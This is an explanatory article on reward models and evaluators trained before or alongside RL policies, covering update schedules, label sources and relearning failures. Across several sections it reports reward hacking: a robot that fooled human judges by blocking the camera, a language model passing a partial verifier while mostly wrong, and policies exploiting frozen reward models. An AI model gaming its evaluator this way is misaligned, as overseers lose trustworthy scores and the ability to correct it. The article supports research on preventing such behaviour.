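# Training an Evaluator Before or Alongside the Policy It Judges

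## The policy, the reward function and the classifier that judges

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The part of the system that picks actions is called the policy. In a video game, the policy takes in the screen and gives each possible button press a probability. In a language model, it takes in a question and does the same for possible answers. Training repeatedly runs the policy, scores its actions with a number called a reward, and makes the actions that earned more reward more likely.

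Video games come with a built-in score, but most tasks that people care about don't. *Learning Rewards*, a set of Stanford course slides, gives the example of a robot that has to put a pencil case behind a notebook. A person can see at a glance whether the robot has succeeded, but it is hard to write a formula that determines this from camera pixels, and nobody wants to watch every one of many thousands of attempts. So engineers train a second model to judge the attempts and use its output as the score. They then have to decide whether to finish training the judge first and keep it fixed, or continue training it while the policy learns.

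### From a judgement to a number to a change in behaviour

In the method on the Stanford slides, engineers collect pictures of the finished task and pictures of anything else, label them 1 and 0, and train a classifier to tell them apart. Given a new picture, the classifier outputs a probability of success, say 0.8. A reward function turns that probability into a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase it.

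The choice of reward function matters, though the easiest option is to use the classifier's probability directly. Liu's *Reward Learning* gives two alternatives, the logarithm of the probability and the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). Suppose the policy changes so that an outcome's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The raw probability reward increases by only 0.009, but the log-odds reward increases by about 2.3, as much as it would if the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.91. A policy trained on log-odds therefore keeps gaining from outcomes that the classifier already accepts, and if the extra confidence comes from a quirk of the lighting, training amplifies the quirk. Liu recommends regularising the classifier to limit its confidence, for roughly this reason.

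An evaluator is any learned model whose judgements are used to set the reward, and a classifier is one kind. A reward model outputs the reward directly, usually after training on people's choices between two answers. A verifier judges whether a solution is correct. A discriminator is a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from example behaviour, such as recordings of a skilled human.

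One network can fill more than one of these roles. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), a single network both writes research reports and evaluates them. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, study an image generator that fills all three roles. The network makes a picture and judges whether it fits the request, and the strength of its "yes" is the reward. A separate judge changes only when somebody trains it, but when the policy and the judge share weights that training adjusts, an update meant for the policy also alters the judge. Chen and Pan call this rewriting the judge, as opposed to exploiting the mistakes of a fixed judge.

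### Why an accurate classifier can still give a bad reward

A classifier that supplies rewards needs a stronger test than the usual one, which is accuracy on examples held back from its training. Those examples show how the policy, or a human demonstrator, behaved before the policy's training began, and training changes the policy's behaviour. The resulting change in the classifier's inputs, as the policy moves away from the data the classifier was fitted to, is called distribution shift.

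Distribution shift is a problem throughout machine learning, but here training pushes the shift in a particular direction, towards outputs that the classifier scores highly, and some of the highest scores are mistakes. According to the Stanford slides, the policy may reach states the classifier was never trained on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, notes that an optimised policy can put much of its probability on outputs that were rare in the evaluator's data or missing from it. So a mistake that affected one attempt in ten thousand at the start, and that no held-back test would have caught, can end up affecting most attempts.

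Whether more labels would fix this depends on which policy's behaviour they describe. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly, which is the realistic case. Fitting it to the starting policy's answers produces the best approximation for those answers. A later policy's answers generally need a different approximation, and even unlimited labels on the old answers would not remove the difference.

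The usual result is overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a higher score from the evaluator still means better behaviour. Researchers have measured where that point lies for language models. Reward hacking, a closely related term, means earning high reward through behaviour that does not achieve what the designers wanted. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is hackable if a policy that maximises it can do worse on the true objective than the policy did before training.

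The standard safeguard is to penalize the policy for drifting from a reference, usually the starting policy. Engineers measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference using the KL divergence, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. This keeps the policy near the region where the evaluator was accurate, but it also holds back real improvement, because it penalizes good departures from the reference as well as bad ones.

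### The schedule: frozen, refreshed or joint

If distribution shift is the problem, an obvious remedy is to keep the evaluator up to date. The choice of schedule determines how often to update it.

Engineers train a frozen evaluator beforehand and leave it unchanged while the policy trains. A score of 0.8 therefore means the same thing on the last day of training as on the first, and anyone can test the evaluator thoroughly before use. But the evaluator goes out of date, and the policy can keep exploiting any mistake it finds in the evaluator until training ends.

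A refreshed evaluator is retrained at intervals and stays fixed in between. In *ImageRSI* (2026), a system for generating and repairing images, the judge stays fixed within a task and is retrained offline between rounds of data collection. Refreshing limits how long the policy can be rewarded for exploiting a mistake in the evaluator. Between refreshes, though, the evaluator has all the weaknesses of a frozen one, and each round of retraining can make it worse at judging older behaviour. The interval is also hard to choose. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), refreshing too often wastes information in the labels already collected, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Without labelled examples from those regions, this shift is hard to detect.

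Joint training updates the evaluator and the policy in the same loop, each on data that the other affects. *Cooper* (2025) does this with a language model and its reward model. Joint training differs only in degree from refreshing the evaluator frequently. Ackermann and colleagues would ideally correct their reward model after every policy update, but that takes too much computation, so they correct it at intervals of several updates.

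The hazard of joint training is a feedback loop. *Open Problems* describes one version, in which features that the reward model overrates become more common in the policy's output, and so in the evaluator's next batch of data. Features that it underrates disappear, so no one can label them and the error becomes difficult to undo. The loop can also be unstable, with the policy and evaluator continually adjusting to each other without settling. Or they can settle into agreement, with the evaluator approving whatever the policy does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other without outside grounding can converge on shared shortcuts.

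### The label source: evidence, assumption or the evaluator's own verdicts

That warning depends heavily on the condition "without outside grounding". Retraining an evaluator requires labels for the new behaviour, and two systems on the same schedule can fare very differently depending on who or what supplies those labels.

Labels can come from evidence that is independent of the evaluator's opinion, such as a person's inspection of the result, a reading from a sensor on the shelf, or a test that runs the program. These labels are the most informative and usually the most expensive.

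The Stanford slides propose adding every state that the policy visits to the classifier's examples of failure. This assumes that every visited state is a failure, so no one has to inspect them. If the classifier wrongly classifies a state as a success, it is later trained to reject that state. However, some of the visited states are successes, and their number grows as the policy improves.

The damage is limited if each training batch holds equal numbers of true successes and policy outcomes. In the worst case, the policy succeeds every time in just the ways that the success examples show. Success then appears equally often under both labels, and the classifier gives it 0.5. If the policy succeeds less often, real successes score above 0.5, and a trick that appears only in the policy's attempts scores close to zero. Successes therefore still score higher than tricks, but only if the examples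 cover that kind of success. The classifier would not be able to distinguish a new way of doing the task well from a trick.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) creates new comparisons for the reward model from the policy's answers before and after an update. This assumes that the update improved the answers, an assumption only as reliable as the reward used for the update.

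Engineers can train the evaluator on its own judgements of the new behaviour, which are the easiest labels to obtain. This may make the evaluator more consistent or more confident on unfamiliar material, but the labels contain no information about which judgements were wrong.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of that last claim for reinforcement learning with a fixed automatic verifier. The proof compares two worlds where the verifier accepts the same answers, all of which are correct in the first world and some of which are wrong in the second. The rewards, policy updates and training logs are therefore identical, so an alarm that inspects only the logs must go off equally often in both worlds, even though the first has no errors to find. More logging or a better alarm does not help. The proof assumes that there is no evidence about correctness besides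 the verifier. An engineer who can rule out some accepted answers on other grounds already has a small independent source of evidence.

Moya and colleagues also tried this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After training on the verifier's reward, the model passed the check on 99.4 per cent of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2 per cent. In another run, independent audits revealed the true labels of a random quarter of the accepted answers, and the researchers used a correction computed from those labels to steer the policy's updates. Correctness reached 95.2 per cent. The set-up made cheating likely, because the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on as many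 cheating answers as correct ones, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. They do bear on the relation between the two choices, because the verifier stayed frozen in both runs while the supply of independent labels changed.

Continued learning can also make an evaluator worse. In the experiments of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), the observed reward includes a bonus for hacking. A reward model that kept learning from observed rewards would learn the bonus, so one comparison uses a reward model frozen after an initial period. In one run, however, the policy exploited the frozen model's errors, and the policy's true performance collapsed.

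### A failure that looks like a success

The hardest mistakes to deal with are failures that look like successes. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The camera angle fooled the human judges, and adding visual cues to the scene fixed the problem. Human labels are independent evidence only to the extent that the humans can see what happened.

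A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a failure spreads. Suppose that at the start 10 per cent of a robot's attempts are real successes, which the classifier scores at 0.9. Another 2 per cent are look-alikes, failures that appear identical on camera to a very neat success, and these score 1.0. The remaining 88 per cent are obvious failures and score 0. Every update multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(r/0.5), where r is its score, and then rescales the three probabilities to sum to one.

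Practical algorithms approximate this rule. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the exact solution when the policy maximises its reward minus a KL penalty on the distance from its most recent version. The penalty's weight here is 0.5. The following numbers are for a frozen classifier.

| Updates | Real successes | Look-alikes | Obvious failures | Average score |
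|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 88.0% | 0.110 |
| 1 | 37.1% | 9.1% | 53.9% | 0.424 |
| 3 | 71.2% | 26.0% | 2.8% | 0.900 |
| 4 | 68.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% | 0.927 |
| 8 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% | 0.950 |
| 9 | 45.3% | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.955 |
| 20 | 8.4% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.992 |

The average score rises throughout training, so anyone watching only the score would think the run was going very well. The rate of real success peaks after the third update and then falls, which is overoptimisation. By the twentieth update it is below its starting value, so the example meets even the strict definition of a hackable reward.

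The rate at which look-alikes gain on successes depends on the difference between their scores. Here that difference is 0.1, so each update multiplies the ratio of look-alikes to successes by exp(0.1/0.5), or exp(0.2), which is about 1.22. He and colleagues derive the same dependence on the score difference for image generators. Successes start five times as common, and (ln 5)/0.2 is just over 8, so the look-alikes overtake them at the ninth update. If the look-alikes had started ten times rarer still, this would have taken only eleven or twelve more updates. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes that, in the long run, repeated updates of this kind give all the probability to whichever outcome scores highest.

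If real successes and look-alikes had scored exactly the same, the ratio between them would never have changed, and look-alikes would have kept their one-in-six share of what the classifier accepts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the ratio stays constant in this case for the same multiplicative rule. If the KL penalty had pulled towards the original policy throughout training, with the same weight, training would have stopped at the table's second row. Look-alikes would have stayed at 9 per cent, but real successes would also have stayed at 37 per cent.

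Suppose the engineers intervene after the fourth update, when the ratio of successes to look-alikes has fallen from 5 to about 2.2. The outcome depends on the labels they use. To isolate the effect of the label source, the comparison ignores instability and makes three assumptions that real classifiers and policies don't fully meet: the classifier learns its new labels immediately, other scores change only if the labels change them, and the policy follows the rule exactly.

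Suppose someone checks the robot's attempts in person and labels the look-alikes as failures. Retraining on these independent labels cuts the look-alikes' score from 1.0 to 0.1, assuming the classifier has some input, perhaps a second camera, that lets it distinguish them from real successes. Real successes now score 0.8 higher than look-alikes. One policy update multiplies the ratio of real successes to look-alikes by exp(1.6), or nearly 5, raising it from about 2.2 to about 11. Real successes rise from 69 to 92 per cent of attempts.

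Suppose instead that the engineers label every outcome of the current policy a failure and train the classifier on balanced batches. Look-alikes occur only among the outcomes labeled as failures, so an ideal classifier with the same second camera scores them at 0. Real successes occur under both labels and score about 0.59. The ratio rises to about 7 in one update, so here the false assumption gives most of the benefit of actually inspecting the outcomes.

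Finally, suppose the engineers retrain the classifier on its own verdicts. It has been scoring look-alikes 1.0, so they enter the new training data as clear successes, and their score stays at 1.0. Chen and Pan found something similar in practice: refreshing a judge on its own labels did not restore its calibration. In the example, the ratio keeps shrinking by the same factor at every update, and the look-alikes overtake at the ninth, as they would have without retraining.

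## Learning a reward from human comparisons in Atari games

Someone who watches the policy's latest attempts can label them without relying on the evaluator's output. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built a training loop around such a person in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Joint training for deep networks that learn from human preferences began with this paper. Earlier researchers had also learned rewards from preferences, but on much smaller problems, where a weighted sum of hand-chosen features could serve as the reward. Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and tried them on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games.

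All of these tasks come with a true score. The researchers hid it from the policy, and on Atari they blacked out the part of the screen that displays it. They kept the score for measuring results, which makes any overoptimisation visible.

### Three processes and a formula

Three processes run at the same time, without waiting for one another. In the first, the policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts. The second shows a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, rates the two as equal, or says they can't be compared. Pairs that can't be compared are discarded. The third fits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

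Contractors needed three to five seconds to compare each pair, and each experiment used between half an hour and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1 per cent of the policy's behaviour. According to OpenAI, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human answers, which took less than an hour to give, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

The reward model outputs a number for each moment of play, but people only compare clips, so the method needs a link between the two. Let R1 and R2 be the predicted rewards of the two clips, each added up over the length of the clip. The model's probability that the person prefers the first clip is

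P = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Chess ratings are based on the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

Suppose the first clip has a predicted reward of 2 and the second a predicted reward of 1. Then P is about 0.73. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. A training step raises the reward of the chosen clip and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, so less probable answers change the rewards more. For a tie, the target is one half for each clip, which pulls the two rewards together.

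People also press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which keeps the model's probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. A wrong press can then add at most about 3 to the loss. Without this assumption, a wrong press on two clips whose predicted rewards were 10 apart would add about 10, and a few such mistakes could distort the whole reward.

### Training against a reward that keeps changing

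Retraining the reward model changes the policy's objective during training. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), retraining reduces distribution shift but also creates this changing objective and a feedback loop between the evaluator and the policy. Christiano and colleagues took several steps to cope with the changing objective.

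They chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's action probabilities using its recent behaviour, because other researchers had used them successfully with changing rewards. The alternative was to reuse a large store of past experience, but the stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. For the robots, they used an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. This limit can leave too little exploration when the reward changes, so they adjusted a bonus for varied behaviour.

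They also normalised the rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread. If the model added 5 to the reward of every moment, both clips in a pair would gain equally and every prediction would stay the same. The labels therefore can't prevent the average reward from drifting between updates.

The policy's reward was the average of the normalised outputs of an ensemble of three models, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The researchers also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people, picking those on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

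Finally, the method that started joint training also included some pre-training of the reward model. On Atari, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy and trained the reward model on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before they began training the policy. Otherwise the policy might have irreversibly learned bad behavior from a reward model that was still producing noise. On the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy.

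The results were good for the amount of human effort. With 700 labels, the robot policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. Atari was harder. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 synthetic labels, which a program produced by comparing the true scores of the two clips, worked nearly as well as training on the true score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, synthetic labels never came that close, though the policy still improved substantially.

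### When to spend the labels

After the head start, people answered questions at a declining rate, which Christiano and colleagues called label annealing. On Atari the rate after T frames of training was roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million), so it halved after 5 million frames and fell to a tenth of its initial value after 45 million. Early labels give the policy a usable reward from the start, and later ones let the reward model adapt as the policy reaches new situations. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still uses a declining schedule, for the added reason that longer gaps give the policy time to adapt to each new reward, which makes the next batch of clips more informative.

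The evidence that annealing helps is weak. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, compared declining, constant and increasing schedules with the same total number of labels. Over ten runs each, the declining schedule brought no big gain in most tasks. But the policies had first explored without any task reward, to produce varied behaviour for the teacher to compare. That probably reduced the need for early labels, so this isn't quite a test of the 2017 design.

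A declining rate can also make an existing bias worse. If engineers draw pairs at random from everything the policy has done so far, even a constant rate favours old attempts, because they stay in the draw for longer. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) shows that, at a constant rate, a pair's expected number of labels is proportional to N/(m − 1) − 1, where N is the total number of attempts and m is the number of the later attempt in the pair. With 100 attempts, a pair whose later attempt is the 11th gets nine times as many labels, on average, as one whose later attempt is the 51st.

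Christiano and colleagues limited the influence of old labels differently, by training the Atari reward model on a buffer of only the most recent 3,000. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the buffer no longer contains any comparisons from the head start.

### Labels from the start only

Christiano and colleagues tested whether labels had to be collected throughout training by running a version that gathered them all at the start. The comparison used synthetic labels, 700 on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari (5,000 for the version with early labels only).

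The version that used only early labels performed poorly. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues blame distribution shift. A reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour. This explanation fits Pong well. A policy that presses buttons at random loses points constantly and rarely wins one, so the reward model probably learned little from its clips except that losing a point is bad.

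The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to be "intertwined" with the policy's learning. That goes somewhat further than their experiment, which compared labels on early play with labels on all stages of play. A reward model trained without any examples of competent play is a weak baseline. A more interesting comparison would use a reward model that engineers freeze only after training it on labels collected until the policy became good at the game.

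### Freezing a reward model after a successful run

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tried this on nine games, six of which had appeared in the earlier study. In the other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), a policy is very unlikely to find the rewards by exploring alone, so the researchers started their policies from recordings of a human expert.

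The policy trained for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. The reward model stayed fixed during each round. After each round, an annotator compared clips from the policy's latest play, and the reward model trained further on all the comparisons collected so far. Ibarz and colleagues call this joint training, though strictly the reward model is a refreshed evaluator with a short interval between updates. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 collected before the first round and the rest at a declining rate. In most experiments the annotator was again a program that compared true scores.

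This time the researchers used a value-based learning algorithm that reuses stored experience. To avoid training on outdated rewards, they recomputed the reward for each stored moment with the current reward model whenever the policy learned from it. They also tried sharing weights between the policy and the reward model, since both have to learn visual features from the same screen, but this destabilised training.

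For the frozen experiment, they took the reward model from the best run on each game, fixed it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch for another 50 million steps. The new policy did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than the policies trained with a changing reward, even though having a fully trained, fixed reward from the first step should have made its job easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the true score collapsed.

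Ibarz and colleagues point to several weaknesses that a policy could exploit. The learned reward tracked the true score better over 1,000 steps than over the 25 steps of a single clip. An annotator's answer applies to a whole clip, so the reward model can credit the wrong moment, such as approaching a treasure rather than picking it up, which is what scores points. A policy could then collect predicted reward by approaching the treasure repeatedly. Comparisons also give little information about the size of a reward, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100.

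They concluded that training against a changing reward is "not intrinsically problematic", since a fixed reward never gave a significantly better result. They also concluded that keeping a person in the loop effectively prevents persistent reward hacking in Atari games, since they found it only with frozen feedback.

The changing reward did not prevent exploitation altogether. In some of those runs, the true score also dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the score recovers because the exploit becomes common enough to appear in the clips, the annotator prefers other clips, and the next reward model scores the exploit lower.

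The declining label rate slows this correction. Spreading 6,300 labels over 500 rounds on their schedule gives about 52 comparisons in the first round and about 5 in the last, and each comparison shows two clips. An exploit that takes up 1 per cent of play would appear in roughly one clip per round early in training, but only about once in ten rounds, or once in a million steps, near the end. Each late label is also added to thousands of earlier ones, because Ibarz and colleagues, unlike Christiano and colleagues, kept them all. A late exploit could therefore become much more common before the reward model changed enough to stop it.

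### A new policy, a fixed reward and no more labels

The frozen experiment does not isolate the benefit of joint training, because it changed several things at once. The reward stopped changing, no new labels arrived, and the policy was a new one that had not produced any of the clips the reward model learned from. The result therefore mixes the effect of freezing a reward with the effect of reusing it for a new policy, which researchers later studied as a separate problem.

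The labels used to train the frozen reward covered one policy's play from its first attempts to its best, but not the parts of the game it never reached. A new policy can take a different route and reach those parts. This may explain why the failures occurred in exactly the three games that are hardest to explore, where a single run probably leaves much of the game unseen.

The new policy also trained on the final version of the reward model for much longer, 50 million steps compared with at most 100,000 for the original policy. The effective gap is smaller than this factor of 500, because each round added only a few labels, so the original policy had already trained on late versions that must have been very similar. Still, part of the difference in results could come from giving the new policy more time to find the reward model's mistakes.

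These confounds also weaken the first of the two conclusions. If a steady reward makes learning easier but a lack of new labels makes it worse, the two effects could cancel out in the six games where freezing the reward did not do much damage. The experiment measures only their combined effect, so a changing reward could still make learning harder.

An experiment that stops the labels but keeps the same policy would help. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained simulated robots on a limited number of labels. After the last label, the reward model stayed fixed while the same policy continued to learn. In some of the harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, progress then stagnated. This is much milder than the collapse in Hero, which suggests that reuse may account for a good part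 of the damage there. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and algorithms differ and the robots had no expert recordings to start from.

Hu and colleagues also kept the number of labels the same and changed which behaviour they described. Their standard method collects labels on the policy's most recent attempts, usually the last ten. When they drew 20 or 50 per cent of the clips from the policy's entire history instead, performance on the walking and running tasks declined. The reward model kept receiving labels and retraining in every version, so the decline came from replacing some labels on current behaviour with labels on older behaviour, which were less useful.

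Ackermann and colleagues ran the opposite test on language models, updating the reward model without any new labels. They retrained it on the old comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current policy was likely to produce. On a summarisation task, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 59.6 to 71.7 per cent. But they had also changed the KL penalty to measure drift from a more recent policy, and this change alone gave 67.5 per cent with the reward model fixed. Updating the reward model therefore added about four percentage points, based on a single run of each version.

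| Experiment | Reward model updated | New labels | Same policy throughout | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploits appear but are temporary |
| Ibarz and colleagues, frozen | No | No | No | Much worse in three of nine games |
| Christiano and colleagues, early labels only | No | No | Yes | Poor results, endless volleys in Pong |
| Hu and colleagues, after the last label | No | No | Yes | Progress stagnates in some tasks |
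| Ackermann and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Modest gain from updating alone |

In these experiments, the main benefit seems to come from new labels on current behaviour, with updating the reward model mostly a way to incorporate them. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), whose team overlapped with those of both Atari studies, interpret the results from frozen reward models similarly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They say that without further feedback from the user, nobody can correct the loopholes the policy discovers.

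The timing of the updates seems to matter less. When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators, new labels arrived only about every 12 rounds, or some 40 batches in a whole run, while the program supplied labels after every round. The results were similar in most games. The human labels were slower and also contained errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, but a long delay evidently didn't ruin training.

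Bad labels did more harm, and updating the reward model more often would only have taught it the annotators' preferences faster. In Breakout and Pong, human feedback gave clearly worse results than the program's feedback, even though new labels kept arriving. The annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the reward model learned this preference from them. The policy could then sometimes gain by dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalized deaths, although the game's score does not, and the policy became passive.

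Even with good labels, an update can make the policy worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed hand-written reward and corrects it using comparisons. Under several of the methods tested, performance oscillated or declined as more comparisons came in, because a small change in the reward could cause a large change in the policy. If engineers have a true score, they can use it to keep the best version. But these methods are meant for tasks without one, where engineers would need another way to tell good updates from bad ones.

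Labels on current behaviour are also only reactive, as Leike and colleagues note, since the policy has to do something before anyone can object to it. An Atari policy that discovers a loophole loses some points until the next batch of labels, but a physical robot could break its own hardware or injure someone the first time it exploits one. To prevent that, the reward model would have to correctly score behaviour that no policy has tried yet.

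## Reusing a jointly trained reward on a new policy

Joint training produces a policy and a reward model. Watching the policy do its task well may not show that the reward model is good too. In the frozen-reward Atari runs, new policies trained on reward models from the best runs failed in three games. Ibarz and colleagues described that experiment in about half a page. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about this kind of experiment.

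The policy that trains alongside the reward model is called the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. The relearner is a new policy that starts from random initial weights and trains on the frozen reward model after the joint training ends. A relearning failure occurs when the relearner does badly on the true reward even though the sampler did well.

This can happen because the sampler learned from a long series of reward models, each of which only had to be accurate for behaviour close to the sampler's own at the time. The relearner gets only the last model in the series and has to use it at every stage, including its first clumsy attempts.

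### Better samplers and worse relearners

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward and loses some for effort. A program supplied 2,000 comparisons per run, in 50 equal rounds, with some random errors. McKinney and colleagues varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each learned reward, using the same algorithm as for the sampler.

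More training raised the sampler's true returns but lowered those of the relearners. Anyone who chose a setting by the sampler's returns would therefore have picked the worst reward model for reuse.

Every setting used the same number of comparisons, but they covered different behaviour. The 8-million-step sampler trained for 160,000 steps per round. After five rounds it had trained for 800,000 steps, nearly as many as the 1-million-step sampler's whole run, and 90 per cent of the comparisons were still to come. McKinney and colleagues examined the comparisons from one run of each kind. Those from the 8-million-step run clustered at high true rewards, while those from the 1-million-step run covered the range of true rewards much better.

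They suggest that this imbalance caused the failures. A comparison affects only the difference between two clips' predicted rewards. If nearly all the clips show fast running, the answers teach the reward model to rank a very fast run above a fairly fast one. They give it little information about whether getting up should score above lying on the ground, which a new policy has to learn first. The early comparisons of clumsy movement are still in the data, but they are too few to influence the fit much.

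This is a hypothesis, which researchers could test by adding comparisons of clumsy movement and checking whether the relearners recover. It does fit a result that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* When the reward has low variance over the outputs a policy is likely to produce, the policy gets nearly the same reward for all of them and has little to learn from. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger.

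Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Razin and colleagues construct two reward models that each give a high reward to a different good answer and the same low reward to everything else. Training with either model is fast if the starting policy sometimes produces the answer that model rewards highly, and can be arbitrarily slow if the policy almost never does. Training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly. So a reward that is excellent for a sampler that already runs could be nearly useless for a robot that can't stand up.

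If the hypothesis is right, favouring comparisons of recent behaviour when collecting labels, as Christiano and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did, helps the policy trained alongside the reward but leaves out the examples that a new policy would need early in training.

### False rewards in places the sampler avoids

McKinney and colleagues found another kind of relearning failure in a gridworld, a small grid of cells with an inside room and an outside room joined by a narrow gap. The policy earns reward for staying inside. Samplers mostly did so, and the comparisons therefore contained little about the outside room. The reward network still scored each outside cell, and it scored some of them higher than any inside cell. A relearner could then head for a worthless cell. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse,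 with returns near zero.

The researchers then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five and averaged their outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same as before, so their scores did not reflect the improvement in the reward.

A rough calculation shows why averaging can have such a large effect. Suppose the outside room has 200 cells, the network's errors there are independent and normally distributed, and the best inside cell scores two standard deviations above the outside average. The chance that at least one outside cell scores higher is about 99 per cent. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation of the errors by about 2.2, which reduces that chance to below one in a thousand. Real networks make similar errors in neighbouring cells, so the actual difference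 between using one network and averaging five is less extreme.

The calculation also assumes that the five networks make different mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, if the reward models are unbiased, the gap between the resulting policy's true reward and the best achievable shrinks at a rate of 1/√n as the number of models n grows. If the models share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the one that is best under their biased average. In experiments on language models, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several real reward hacks that ensembles didn't prevent. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several evaluators to score answers to school maths problems, but extended training still raised the reward while accuracy fell.

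McKinney and colleagues are cautious about how far their results extend. HalfCheetah's true reward is essentially a linear function of the reward model's inputs, and they don't know whether the Atari failures have the same cause. They also warn that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not help at larger scale. Their HalfCheetah reward model was a single network, so they didn't test whether an ensemble would have helped there.

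In a smaller gridworld with a single goal, longer sampler training did not noticeably hurt the relearners, although by one measure the learned reward moved further from the true one after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple environment the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward each time or explores too little for reward learning to work, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

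There may be a simpler reason why the gridworlds showed one kind of failure and not the other. There, the researchers calculated the relearner's policy directly from the frozen reward instead of training it by trial and error. The relearner therefore had no early stage of training in which poor guidance could hold it back, but a falsely high reward anywhere on the grid could still mislead it.

### Rewards that did train new policies

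Relearning often works. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) repeated the test on other simulated robots. On a two-legged walker, relearners usually did slightly worse than samplers. On a four-legged robot, results with ordinary reward models depended on the number of labels. The researchers also trained a version of the reward model to predict what would happen next. With more than 200 labels on the four-legged robot, this version's relearners beat its samplers and learned faster than policies trained on the true reward.

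Keeping failures in the data may help too. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) trains classifiers alongside a policy to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones in tasks such as opening a cabinet door. The environment reports which stage each attempt reached, and the classifiers train on stored past attempts, so their data still includes failures after the policy has become good. New policies trained with the resulting rewards on objects the original policy had never handled did better than those trained with only a success signal.

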